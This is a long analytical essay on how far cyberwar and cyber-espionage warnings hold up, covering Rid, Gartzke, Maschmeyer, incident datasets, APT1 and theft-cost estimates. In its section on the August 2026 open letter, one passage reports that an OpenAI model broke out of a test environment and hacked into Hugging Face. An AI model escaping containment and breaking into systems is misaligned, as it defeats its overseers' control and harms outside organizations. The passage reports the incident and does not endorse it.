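Jeremy Epstein, who had worked on security in the software industry, answered Brito and Watkins in *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that if someone rattles your doorknob thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighborhood. He also thought governments should rely on experts rather than demand public statistics before paying for defenses, since nobody asks for an open count of foreign spies before funding the CIA. The public would find that advice hard to follow when officials choose which experts it hears from, as they did over Iraq.

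Epstein's best argument, which doesn't rely on secret information, is that an adversary could deliberately cause a blackout like the accidental one in 2003. That blackout shows that a huge one is possible, but not that a hacker could start one or would want to. The 2003 failure began partly with overgrown trees touching power lines, which no hacker can arrange, although a hacker might be able to set off the chain of failures that followed.

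Epstein also accuses Brito and Watkins of claiming that denial-of-service attacks were the only verifiable ones, and replies that hackers had also attacked water systems. But in their published article, Brito and Watkins say only that Clarke and Knake had offered little else as evidence. Still, both sides complained that the government kept too much about the threat secret, and Epstein "reluctantly" agreed that defense contractors had flocked to cybersecurity for the money. But researchers had been discussing the problems long before the contractors arrived.

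The skeptics have been right so far about the scenario itself. According to Chatham House, none of the predicted collapses had happened as of late 2024. Epstein was right that the danger to infrastructure was real and growing. The passage on foreign hackers in the power grid is now the weakest part of Brito and Watkins's article. They dismissed the claim as speculation, which fairly described the evidence in 2011. But the American government has since reported that China has infiltrated critical infrastructure, though being inside a system is still different from having planted a program that can destroy it.

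### Effects on news coverage and on security

News coverage, like speeches, could distort the public's picture of hacking. In *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, Makridis, Maschmeyer and Smeets counted the news stories about each hacking operation that commercial security companies had reported, then used regression to see which features went with heavy coverage. They guessed that the press would prefer destructive operations, important targets, sophisticated methods and attackers from hostile countries.

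Only the prediction about sophistication clearly held. Operations that used a zero-day, a software flaw still unknown to its maker, received significantly more coverage. Disruptive and destructive operations got more stories than espionage, but the difference was not statistically significant. Blaming Russia, China, Iran or North Korea made no significant difference either. Operations against military and financial targets received less coverage, though the researchers had expected more. All the features together explained only a limited part of the variation in coverage.

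These results don't fit the idea that journalists simply chase doom or foreign enemies. A zero-day is also a reasonable sign that an operation was serious. The researchers describe a "double bias", in which companies choose which operations to report and journalists then choose among those. The study can measure only the second choice. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker*, which follows outlets in nine EU countries, shows another distortion. Since January 2023, denial-of-service attacks have made up 30 percent of the incidents in the media but only 15 percent of those in EuRepoC's database. So crude attacks are overrepresented among the incidents that make the news, even if sophisticated ones get more stories each.

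There is little evidence that frightening people makes them more secure. The advisory board that thought luck was running out in 1991 complained in 2002 that security in practice had not changed much. Panetta said in 2012 that too few companies had invested in even the basics, and in 2024 Chatham House called the adoption of basic measures in Britain uneven. Security might have been worse without the warnings, but no one can observe what the same companies would have done without them. Epstein had seen executives discount cyber threats because nobody could give them hard data, which suggests that a vivid scenario is a poor substitute for data inside a company.

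Governments may respond more readily. Lawson thinks doom scenarios helped create the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator and the military's Cyber Command. But even Panetta's speech failed in its immediate purpose, because the Senate blocked the Cybersecurity Act the following month.

### The open letter of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI published an open letter about hacking with more than 100 other signatories. They included Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as well as banks, insurers and security vendors, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). TechInformed later put the number of signatories at more than 150. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories warn that defenders have "a limited window" and that attacks using AI will become far more widespread and sophisticated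 "in the coming months". They say hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure are at risk.

Like Panetta's speech, the letter mentions water supplies, and its warning that a window is closing serves the same purpose as a warning that luck is about to run out. Many signatories also sell what they recommend. They ask governments to speed up "trusted access programs", which give approved defenders the use of powerful AI models supplied by AI companies. Sophos, a security company, welcomed the letter in a post that also promoted its own products.

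Unlike the older warnings, the letter describes no collapse and gives no death toll. Most of its advice is ordinary: fix known flaws, limit who can access what, and pay for security at hospitals and water utilities that can't afford it. The signatories could also point to recent events. Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* recounts that a month before the letter, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and signed the letter. The same article recalls Anthropic's accusation that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets in 2025 and breached several. Both cases involved real break-ins, but neither disabled a hospital or a water plant.

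News reports made the warning firmer. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that organizations now have only months to prepare. The letter uses "months" to describe when attacks will spread, and does not specify how long organizations have to prepare.

| Claim in the letter | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread in the coming months | Yes, given a definition, an earlier count and an end date |
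| They will become far more sophisticated | Only with an agreed measure, such as how often attackers use zero-days |
| Defenders have a limited window | No, because a window of any length would fit |
| Hospitals and water plants are at risk | No, because any risk above zero would fit |
| AI gives defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses | Yes, by counting the flaws that defenders find with AI and then fix |

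The forecast about widespread attacks is the most useful of these claims, but it still needs work. Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. If nearly all hackers use AI for routine tasks, nearly every attack will be "AI-enabled" and the forecast will come true even if the attacks do no more damage than before. A better version would predict the amount of damage, for example that twice as many hospitals will lose their computer systems to hackers in the year after the letter as in the year before.

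The signatories wrote about attackers using AI, not stealing it, so even an accurate forecast would not show whether China wants a company's model weights. It would be relevant to the second step of the chain, because tools that make it easier to break into a hospital may also make it easier to break into an AI company.

A quiet year could mean that the forecast was wrong or, as the signatories could say, that organizations had listened. Counts of attempted and successful attacks would help distinguish these explanations. If attempts rise sharply and few succeed, the defenses probably worked, but if attempts never rise, the forecast was probably wrong. OpenAI and the other signatories propose tracking how many organizations are protected, how fast defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. These measure the defense and would not show whether the predicted wave of attacks had arrived.

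## How often states use cyber attacks, and why so rarely

Testing a forecast that cyber attacks will become more widespread requires an earlier count for comparison. Political scientists began counting cyber attacks between hostile states in the early 2010s, and found fewer and milder attacks than the warnings of the time suggested. Other scholars had theories about why. They accepted that hacking is useful for spying, but doubted that it could do much of what states use armed force for.

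### Rid's definition of war

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid argues that cyberwar has never happened and says he does not expect it to. He uses the definition of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, for whom an act of war is violent, serves as a means to an end, and has a political purpose. According to Rid, no known cyber attack has had all three features. States instead use computers for sabotage, subversion and espionage, all of which are much older than computers.

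The premise about violence is the weak one. Stone objected in *Cyber War Will Take Place* (2013) that force, violence and lethality are different things. Bombing an empty factory kills nobody, but most people would call it an act of war, so a program that wrecks the same factory could be one too. Rid replied in *More Attacks, Less Violence* (2013) that code cannot hurt a human body directly. An attacker who wants to injure people has to find a machine that could do it and turn it into a weapon, which makes violence by hacking harder but not impossible.

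Even if Rid is right about the word "war", that conclusion doesn't help much in estimating how dangerous cyber attacks are. Wiping 30,000 computers at an oil company does the same damage whatever it is called. Gartzke (2013) similarly objects in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that if states could get what they want by hacking, hacking could replace war without meeting the definition of war.

### What an attacker would gain

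Gartzke therefore asks whether hacking can do the work of war, and argues as follows:

1. States attack when they expect to gain by it, not whenever they are able to. The United States could probably conquer Canada, for example, and doesn't.
2. Force brings gains in two ways. A state can seize something, or it can use punishment and threats to change what an opponent does.
3. Most damage from hacking is temporary. It shifts the balance of power only if the attacker sends in troops or bombers before the victim recovers.
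4. A threat works only if the victim believes it. But a state that proves it can shut down a phone network also alerts the victim to the weakness, which the victim can then fix.

So cyber attacks on their own should be rare, and serious ones should mostly accompany ordinary wars. Gartzke calls cyber weapons "use and lose" capabilities, unlike stealth aircraft. When the United States revealed in the 1990s that it had planes that could evade radar, other countries were slow to find countermeasures, so the planes remained frightening.

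Gartzke also imagines a different Pearl Harbor, in which Japanese bombs disable the American ships for only days or weeks. Japan would have started a total war with a stronger country and gained almost nothing, unless it could invade while the ships were disabled. On this view, strong states fighting weaker ones are best placed to use cyberwar. An American plan called Nitro Zeus fits this prediction. According to *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022), the plan would have disrupted Iran's air defenses at the start of a larger attack.

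Ransomware doesn't fit the fourth premise well. Criminals lock a victim's files and sell the key, so the damage lasts until the victim pays or rebuilds, and the attack itself makes the threat believable. Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American East Coast, paid a ransomware gang in 2021, and Healey thinks such attacks are becoming more important to national security. Still, a company that pays to get its files back gives up much less than a government that surrenders territory or drops an ally.

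### What Stuxnet cost

*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) uses the attack on Iran's centrifuges to test the idea of a "cyber revolution". According to this idea, hacking helps weak states against strong ones, attacking is getting easier and defending harder, and anonymity undermines deterrence. But Stuxnet was an attack by two strong states, the United States and Israel, on a weaker one. The Iranians had kept default passwords and left publicly known flaws unfixed, yet the attackers still needed years of planning and reconnaissance. They also chose to make the centrifuges less efficient instead of causing a catastrophic breakdown, because a bigger effect would have given them away. Lindsay reasons that if the best-placed attackers got so little for so much work, weaker ones should expect less.

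In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters between Lindsay and the political scientist Lucas Kello, Lindsay cites reports that the Bush administration authorized $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. That sum covered more than Stuxnet and left out what the agencies had already spent on staff and equipment, so it shows only that the operation was far beyond an ordinary hacker's means.

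According to a brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, which takes Kello's side of the debate, the same operation achieved some of what an airstrike would have, with less risk of a regional war. The brief accepts that high costs limit what weak attackers can gain, but denies that this gives the defender an advantage. Both readings can be correct, because an attack can be too expensive for most countries and still be worth the money to one whose alternative is bombing. A single case also can't establish how much the next attack will cost, since the first weapon of any kind usually costs more than later ones.

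### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, tries to explain why cyber operations disappoint in general. Hackers work by secretly exploiting flaws in a system that somebody else designed and owns. They have to learn how the system works, which takes time, and they have to stay hidden, because a victim who discovers them can delete their programs and close the flaw. From these two premises Maschmeyer derives a trade-off among three things an attacker wants:

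- speed, the time from the start of development to the effect
- intensity, which combines how badly the attack affects each target with how many targets it reaches
- control, over both the victim's system and the consequences.

An attacker who hurries makes mistakes and loses control. Attacking more machines, or more sensitive ones, makes the attacker more likely to get caught, and taking every precaution may require years. A state usually needs speed, strong effects and control together to achieve anything important, so most operations will be too slow, too weak or too unreliable to affect the outcome of a conflict.

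Maschmeyer tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine, four of them by Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Ukraine undid the damage within 20 hours, and the election went ahead |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power back within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Only part of the intended effect, over within 75 minutes |
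| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a huge scale and spread far beyond its targets |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked data at about 200 targets, most of them in Russia |

The last two cases, NotPetya and BadRabbit, are the best evidence for the theory because they used largely the same code. Sandworm spent twice as long on BadRabbit, made the encryption reversible and stopped the program from spreading by itself. These changes gave it the control it lacked with NotPetya and removed nearly all of the effect. However, none of the five cases tested Maschmeyer's prediction that extra speed reduces both intensity and control, and all five come from one conflict.

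Healey accepts the trade-offs but thinks Maschmeyer overstates them. The commanders who bombed Germany in the Second World War also had to balance speed, scale and control, and nobody concludes that bombing is useless. He objects more specifically that some operations reach many victims at once. The Russian hackers behind SolarWinds got access to 18,000 organizations through one company's software and exploited more than a hundred of them. Maschmeyer answered in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that cyber operations become less effective, and so less attractive, as a state's goals become more important and urgent.

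Gartzke and Maschmeyer are both skeptics, but they make different predictions about how often states will use cyber attacks. Gartzke expects few stand-alone attacks. Maschmeyer expects capable states to keep trying despite a high failure rate, as they did with older kinds of covert action. A count of attacks could therefore be evidence for one prediction and against the other.

### Counting attacks between rivals

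Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, set out to record the cyber attacks that had happened rather than speculate about what could happen. They studied pairs of rival states, such as India and Pakistan. In early results from 2012, quoted by Shostack + Friends Blog in *The Fog of Reporting on Cyberwar*, they found 95 attacks in eleven years, involving only 20 of 124 pairs. Averaged over all the pairs, this is about one attack per pair every 14 years. The journal article reports a slightly higher total of about 110 incidents (single operations), grouped into 45 disputes (runs of related incidents between the same two states).

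The early results used a severity scale from five (minimal damage) to one (an attack that directly caused a death). No attack was rated more severe than a three, which was Stuxnet's score.

They also calculated that a state was 600 times more likely to suffer a terrorist attack than a cyber attack. That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the cyber figure covers only attacks between rival governments, while the terrorism figure includes attacks by any group.

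They also tested whether relations between two rivals got worse after an incident. At Duck of Minerva, they reported that they generally found no statistically significant effect. Denial-of-service attacks were the exception, which surprised them because these attacks do so little damage. One possible reason is that everybody can see a government website go down, while two governments can keep a quieter intrusion secret.

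Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov asked whether hacking helps an army that is already fighting. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), they compared the timing of more than 1,800 cyber attacks with that of about 26,000 military actions in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. If hackers were supporting the troops, the two should have risen together. They found little or no effect on the fighting, and the hackers on both sides seemed unable even to react to events on the battlefield. Data from Syria's civil war gave a similar result. Their method is good at finding a steady pattern across many small attacks, but it could miss one large attack at a decisive moment.

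Russia attempted such an attack in February 2022, as its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network run by Viasat, an American company whose customers included the Ukrainian military. Gartzke had described this combination of a temporary outage and an army ready to exploit it, but the army still failed to take Kyiv. According to Healey, Maschmeyer found that this attack and NotPetya were the two most successful operations of this kind. In April 2022 Sandworm tried an updated version of its 2016 program against the power grid, and Ukraine reported stopping it before it caused a blackout. In December 2023 hackers cut off service for days at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, which had about 24 million customers. The war has brought more serious attacks than the years before it, but none has decided a campaign.

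Maschmeyer observed in 2021 that Sandworm had given up disruptive attacks on Ukraine and returned to pure espionage. That was a fair description of the previous few years, but it was out of date within months.

*Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, October 2022) announced version 2.0 of their dataset of cyber incidents. It has more than 400 incidents from 2000 to 2020, before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and records roughly twice as many a year as the original. Some of the increase may be real, and some may come from better reporting, since governments and security companies publish far more about intrusions than they did in 2005.

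### What the counts leave out

An incident enters the data only if somebody discovers it and makes it public. This matters less for destruction than for spying, because a blackout is hard to hide, although a victim may mistake sabotage for an accident. It matters a great deal for access that a state has gained but not yet used, such as the Chinese group Volt Typhoon's presence in American infrastructure. The data also exclude crime and attacks between states that aren't rivals. Ross (2017) notes in *State-on-state Cyberconflicts* that Valeriano and Maness study a specific subset of cyber events.

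Severity scores depend on judgment, and reasonable people can disagree about whether an attack on a bank belongs at one level or the next. The levels are also not evenly spaced, so an average score means little. Counting incidents gives a small one the same weight as a huge one. Healey suspects that researchers favor attacks with one attacker and one victim partly because these are easier to count, although they are often the least important.

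Eleven years without a deadly cyber attack, like the absence of a cyber Pearl Harbor, are only weak evidence against an event that is possible but rare. A low rate in the past also predicts a low rate in the future only if its causes persist. Healey argues that states held back partly because they were at peace and unwilling to play for higher stakes. If so, the low counts reflect restraint as well as the limits of hacking, and a government that fears for its survival may be less restrained. Cost could change too, and fewer attackers will hold back if an operation like Stuxnet becomes cheap.

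### Gains without attacks

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think the number of attacks is the wrong thing to measure. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), they start from the fact that computer networks keep states in constant contact and new flaws always appear. A state can therefore take designs, money or access without threatening anyone, and keep each operation small enough that the victim doesn't respond with force. These small gains add up over the years and may shift the balance of power. The state that keeps the initiative does best, so they expect all capable states to be active all the time and few to have reason to start a cyberwar.

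The skeptics would accept much of this. Lindsay wrote in 2014 that hacking suits espionage, piracy and protest because it is so bad at coercion and conquest. Both sides therefore expect few destructive attacks, but they disagree about whether a low count is reassuring. Counting attacks can't resolve this, because the count would be low whether hacking achieves little or steady exploitation works well. A measure of the accumulated gains from exploitation would help.

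Maschmeyer found that years of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine had not measurably advanced Russia's goals. But Maschmeyer was testing the effects of disruption, while persistence theory relies heavily on theft. Healey replies that judging operations one at a time can miss their combined effect.

American strategy draws on this argument. The military's Cyber Command tries to confront foreign hackers continually instead of deterring them with threats, an approach it calls "persistent engagement" and "defend forward". Maschmeyer worries that this pressure could lead adversaries to take greater risks, accepting less control in exchange for more damage. Valeriano and Jensen, in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), also argue for restraint.

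### Whether AI has changed the rate

We don't yet know whether AI has made destructive attacks by states more common in 2025 and 2026, and version 2.0 of the incident data ends too early to help. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in 2025 shows that hackers working for a state can use AI to break into organizations. Those hackers weren't trying to destroy anything, so a rise in break-ins of this kind would not count as a rise in cyberwar.

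The theories suggest where AI could have an effect. Maschmeyer wrote in 2021 that AI might help attackers map networks and keep control of large operations, but he expected it to help defenders detect those operations too. Healey doubted that the benefits would be equal, because only a small minority of organizations can afford the best defenses. AI that finds flaws quickly would also weaken two of the older arguments. It would lower the costs that Lindsay stressed, and an attacker who can easily find another flaw has less to fear from "use and lose". Repeated attacks might even cause lasting damage, rather than the temporary damage Gartzke described. But cheaper hacking would not give a state a reason to cause an outage or an army to exploit it.

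Preparation time may change first. Sandworm took 19 months to prepare its first attack on the Ukrainian grid and 31 months to prepare its second. If investigators find that a state prepared a similar attack in a few weeks and hit only the intended targets, the trade-off between speed and control will have weakened, even if the number of attacks per year has not changed.

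## Why doubts about cyberwar do not extend to cyber espionage

Sandworm spent many months preparing each attack on the Ukrainian grid, partly because the power had to fail when and where the hackers wanted. A spy who gets into a network can start copying files the same day. Most of the skeptics' reasons for expecting few destructive attacks concern what the attacker does after breaking in, so they apply poorly to a spy who only wants information.

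The leading skeptics, including Rid and Lindsay, accepted that hacking is useful for spying. Benjamin Jensen, who had joined Valeriano in arguing for restraint in American cyber strategy, told Congress that China was the world's "most egregious actor" in cyber espionage against private targets (Jensen 2023). He cited the same dataset of rival states that skeptics had used to show that cyber conflict was mild.

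### The skeptics' reasons, applied to theft

Gartzke argued that threatening a cyberattack reveals the vulnerability it would exploit. A spy makes no threats and can keep exploiting the same vulnerability until somebody notices. In an experiment described by IGCC, a University of California institute on global conflict, a researcher put 60 decoy computers on the internet. Half resembled defense consultancies, and half resembled ordinary businesses such as fashion boutiques. The defense decoys received fewer attacks, possibly because attackers wanted to preserve a covert source of intelligence, though they may also have suspected a trap.

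Gartzke's other main argument was that damage from hacking is usually temporary. A company can restore wiped computers from backups, but it can't take back a copied design. The copy may lose value as the technology ages, but the victim can do little to speed that up.

Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control applies only partly to espionage. A thief needs access and a way to send files out, but doesn't need to know how a power station will react to a false command. The thief still has to stay hidden, which is harder when copying a lot of data quickly, but one without a deadline can copy it slowly. One Chinese group took 6.5 terabytes from a single organization over ten months, an average of about 21 gigabytes a day.

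Of the reasons for doubting cyberwar, the difficulty of attacks applies best to espionage. Lindsay stressed how much work Stuxnet took, whereas many spies get in by sending an employee a convincing email. That makes it easy to steal from a careless company, but stealing from a well-defended one could still take years and a great deal of money. A long list of careless victims is therefore little evidence about the best-protected targets.

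Fear of retaliation also deters cyber espionage less than cyberwar, because most governments spy and expect others to. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on US government employees, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The records included details of debts, drug use and foreign contacts, which could help a foreign intelligence service find people to recruit or blackmail. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and said the United States would have done the same given the chance. Lohn (2026), a Georgetown University researcher, told a congressional commission that stolen data could have more impact as AI spreads.

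The American government is less tolerant of spying for companies. According to a Belfer Center publication, it accepts that states spy to inform their own decisions, but it considers a state that passes the results to its companies to be sponsoring corporate theft. China has an obvious reason to dislike this distinction, since it permits the kind of spying at which the United States excels.

### APT1 and the agreement of 2015

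Until 2013 the public had little evidence about who was stealing from American companies. That February the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1 ("APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat"). *APT1* describes break-ins at 141 organizations in 20 industries since 2006. Of these, 115 were in the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?*. The hackers took blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results, price lists and executives' emails. In the 91 cases where Mandiant could tell when the access ended, it lasted 356 days on average. The longest lasted 1,764 days, or nearly five years.

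Valeriano and Maness found about 110 incidents among all their pairs of rival states in eleven years, while a single group stole from 141 organizations in about seven. The contrast is striking even though the units differ, since one incident in Valeriano and Maness's count could involve many victims.

Mandiant traced the group APT1 to the part of Shanghai where the Chinese army's Unit 61398 had its headquarters. The hackers' computers used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting in 97 percent of 1,905 observed sessions. Mandiant had written in 2010 that it could not determine how far the Chinese government was involved, but it now thought the evidence was strong enough to change its mind. It acknowledged one unlikely alternative, that a secret organization was doing the same work right outside the unit's gates. APT1's targets also included four of the seven industries China had named as strategic,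 but this was weaker evidence because a group that stole from 20 industries would probably hit several of the seven anyway.

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of the unit. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", as quoted in SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. The pledge covered theft for commercial advantage, so it did not bar either country from stealing the other's personnel files.

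FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, studied Chinese hacking before and after the pledge. It counted 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups with suspected links to China from early 2013, and SecurityWeek reports that 182 of the break-ins affected American organizations. Intrusions fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to a news story reposted in China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016). But FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it, though it may have helped to keep the numbers low.

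To explain the decline, FireEye pointed to reforms in the Chinese government and army, public exposure, and American action such as the indictments. The timing fits the indictments well, but it also fits the reforms. An article from CFR, an American think tank, offers another explanation, that Beijing may have been moving the work from easily detected army hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, and took diplomatic credit for a change it already planned. In that case, some of the decline was in detection rather than in theft.

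FireEye's figures can't settle this, because they cover only the intrusions that the company found at organizations that hired it. Break-ins from the quiet period that investigators discovered later are better evidence, and they include at least one large campaign. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers, whom they linked to the ministry, with a campaign that had reached companies through their IT providers since 2014. Theft had not stopped in any case, since thirteen of the 72 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan in the months after the pledge, according to CIO's *FireEye*. In March 2018 FireEye (2018) described a new wave of intrusions at engineering and maritime organizations. Recorded Future (2023), another security company, found that Chinese operations had become much stealthier.

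The quiet period therefore shows only that something reduced the theft that is easy to detect. This suggests that China's behavior responds to consequences or to orders from its leaders, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much total theft fell.

### The catalog of 300 incidents

A much larger count appeared in March 2026 in *America's Endangered AI*, a Foreign Affairs article arguing that AI companies need better protection. Fred Heiding and Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, wrote that researchers at Harvard and Berkeley had cataloged more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, and that in each case the United States had failed to protect its technology. They did not name the study or explain what made an incident severe.

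The closest public match is *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* by Kao and Tadepalli (2026), an economist from each of those universities. They cover the same years and thank Heiding for help. But they list 164 attempted thefts, 38 of which failed, and attribute 129 of the 164 to China. Heiding and Inglis may have used a longer unpublished list or another study. If they meant this one, they more than doubled the number of Chinese cases and overlooked the failures.

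Kao and Tadepalli searched court records, Justice Department announcements, news stories, security companies' websites and earlier lists for thefts of companies' confidential business information, whether by hackers or employees. They left out technology that companies had to hand over as a condition of doing business in China, as well as breaches that exposed only customer data. They set no minimum for severity. In one case, a manager at the sprinkler maker Orbit Irrigation gave its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor. In another, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets but was arrested before anyone received them.

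Other lists follow different rules. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) counts 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000.

| Count | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: 141 organizations | Victims of one group, 2006 to early 2013 | Other groups, and victims Mandiant did not see |
| FireEye: 262 break-ins | 72 groups, early 2013 to mid-2016 | Break-ins FireEye did not find |
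| CSIS: 224 cases | Spying by Chinese agents and covert influence operations in the US | Smuggling, spying on US firms in China, and over 1,200 lawsuits about intellectual property |
| Kao and Tadepalli: 164 attempts | Theft of US companies' business secrets, 129 cases linked to China | Government files, customer data and forced transfers |

All four counts leave out thefts that nobody discovered or made public, so the true number is surely higher, but that doesn't justify any particular higher number. In 2011 a researcher at McAfee, a security company, investigated breaches at more than fifty organizations and concluded that nearly every large company with valuable secrets had been or soon would be a victim. The researcher divided the world's 2,000 biggest companies into "those that know they've been compromised and those that don't yet know". No company could disprove this, because one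 that searched and found nothing would be counted in the second group.

The lists are also a poor guide to how often attempts succeed. In Kao and Tadepalli's data 77 percent did, but the data leave out thieves who fail at the first password, because there is nothing to prosecute, and thieves who are never caught. It would therefore be a mistake to use that figure for the second step of the four-step chain.

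### Where the national totals come from

Estimates of what this theft costs are much weaker than the evidence that it happens. In July 2012 General Keith Alexander, who led the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, called it "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". He cited $250 billion a year in stolen American intellectual property, credited to the security company Symantec, and $1 trillion spent worldwide on repairing damage from cybercrime, credited to McAfee.

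Peter Maass and Megha Rajagopalan of ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, looked for the origins of both numbers that summer. Symantec had not calculated the $250 billion itself. The trillion came from a 2009 McAfee press release and did not appear in the report that the release announced. McAfee had surveyed about 1,000 companies, which together estimated that they had lost $4.6 billion in intellectual property and spent $600 million on repairs. It then scaled these answers up to the whole world. Some researchers who had contributed to the report were appalled. By then Obama had used the figure in a speech as the value of stolen intellectual property. Three years later Alexander used it as the cost of repairs, which had been only a small part of the losses in the survey.

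A newer figure has a similar history. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. An American counterintelligence chief gave a range of $200 billion to $600 billion in 2021, according to *Chinese espionage in the United States* on Kris Yotam's wiki. That is close to the range of $225 billion to $600 billion published in 2017 by a private panel, the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property. But the panel's range covered every country and included counterfeit goods and pirated software.

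Most of the panel's estimate of losses was for stolen trade secrets. The panel calculated this part by taking 1 to 3 percent of the American economy, a range that an earlier study had based on the size of other illegal activities, such as corruption and tax evasion. For an economy of $18 trillion, that gives $180 billion to $540 billion. The calculation did not include the value of the secrets actually stolen, so the result would have been the same however much Chinese hackers had taken.

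### How one answer can decide a survey

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, by Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research, found that most surveys asking victims what they lost depend on a few very large answers, and that one or two can supply more than half of the total. A few victims suffer most of the losses, so a representative sample of people does not accurately represent losses. Researchers also seldom check the answers.

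SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) quotes an example in which researchers survey 5,000 people and apply the results to a population of 200 million. Each dollar reported becomes $40,000 in the national estimate. Suppose, with invented answers, that 4,900 people report no loss, 99 report losing $100 each and one reports losing $250,000.

| Answers | Reported loss | National estimate |
|---|---|---|
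| 99 people at $100 | $9,900 | $396 million |
| One person | $250,000 | $10 billion |
| Total | $259,900 | $10.4 billion |

One respondent accounts for 96 percent of the national total. If that person lost $25,000 and added a zero by mistake, the correct total is $1.4 billion. Other people's mistakes are unlikely to balance this one because, as Schneier points out in *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, nobody can report a loss below zero.

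Surveys can also underestimate losses. Suppose that one person in 100,000 loses $250,000. The country then has 2,000 such victims, who lose $500 million in total. About 95 percent of surveys this size would miss all of them, while the other 5 percent would estimate their losses at $10 billion or more. An honestly conducted survey is therefore most likely to understate the problem, but the rare survey that greatly overstates it is more newsworthy.

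After a widely doubted estimate that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, Ross Anderson and colleagues examined each type of crime separately in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), keeping criminals' income, victims' losses and spending on defense apart. They found, for example, that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on blocking spam. They refused to add everything into one total, and they gave no figure for industrial espionage because they had no reliable data on it. Banks keep records of card fraud, but a company may never learn that someone has copied its designs. Their work is a good reason to distrust the large totals, though it doesn't show that espionage costs little.

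### What a victim loses

Even a company that knows exactly what a thief copied may not know what the theft cost. Some victims report what they spent developing the technology, and others report the sales they expect to lose. If a design cost $100 million to develop, counting development spending puts the loss at $100 million, although the company still has the design. Counting lost sales puts it at zero if no competitor ever uses the design, and possibly far more than $100 million if one does.

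Heiding and Inglis give two examples, the first stronger than the second. American Superconductor lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value after Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, stole its control software in 2011. The link is direct, since Sinovel used the software in turbines it sold. The second example is Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company. Chinese hackers broke into its systems in 2004, and it declared bankruptcy in 2009. But Nortel had also been through an accounting scandal, and it failed during a global financial crisis, so it is unclear how much the hacking contributed.

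Kao and Tadepalli try to separate the effect of theft from such other causes. They compare companies that suffered a theft with others in the same industry, and find that the victims' revenue was about 40 percent lower within five years. Companies where the theft failed showed no such drop, which is a useful check because thieves had chosen both groups. The economists acknowledge that this check would mislead if badly run companies were both easier to rob and more likely to decline. Their sample also consists of cases serious enough to reach a court or the news, and the losses were concentrated among victims that claimed high damages, so the 40 percent figure should not be applied to every company that finds a hacker in its network.

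Their results for whole industries are less certain. They estimate that American exports in the affected industries fell by 40 percent over ten years, but a draft from three months earlier, Kao and Tadepalli (2025), put the fall at 60 percent. Chinese exports rose even in industries where the theft had failed, so China was probably gaining in those industries anyway. The economists found no sign that theft increased China's share of world exports. If that is right, "transfer of wealth" is a poor description, because the victims' losses did not show up as Chinese gains. The finding also counts against Shedd's claim to a congressional committee that industrial espionage was a key reason for China's rapid economic rise, although export data would not capture any gains inside China or in its armed forces.

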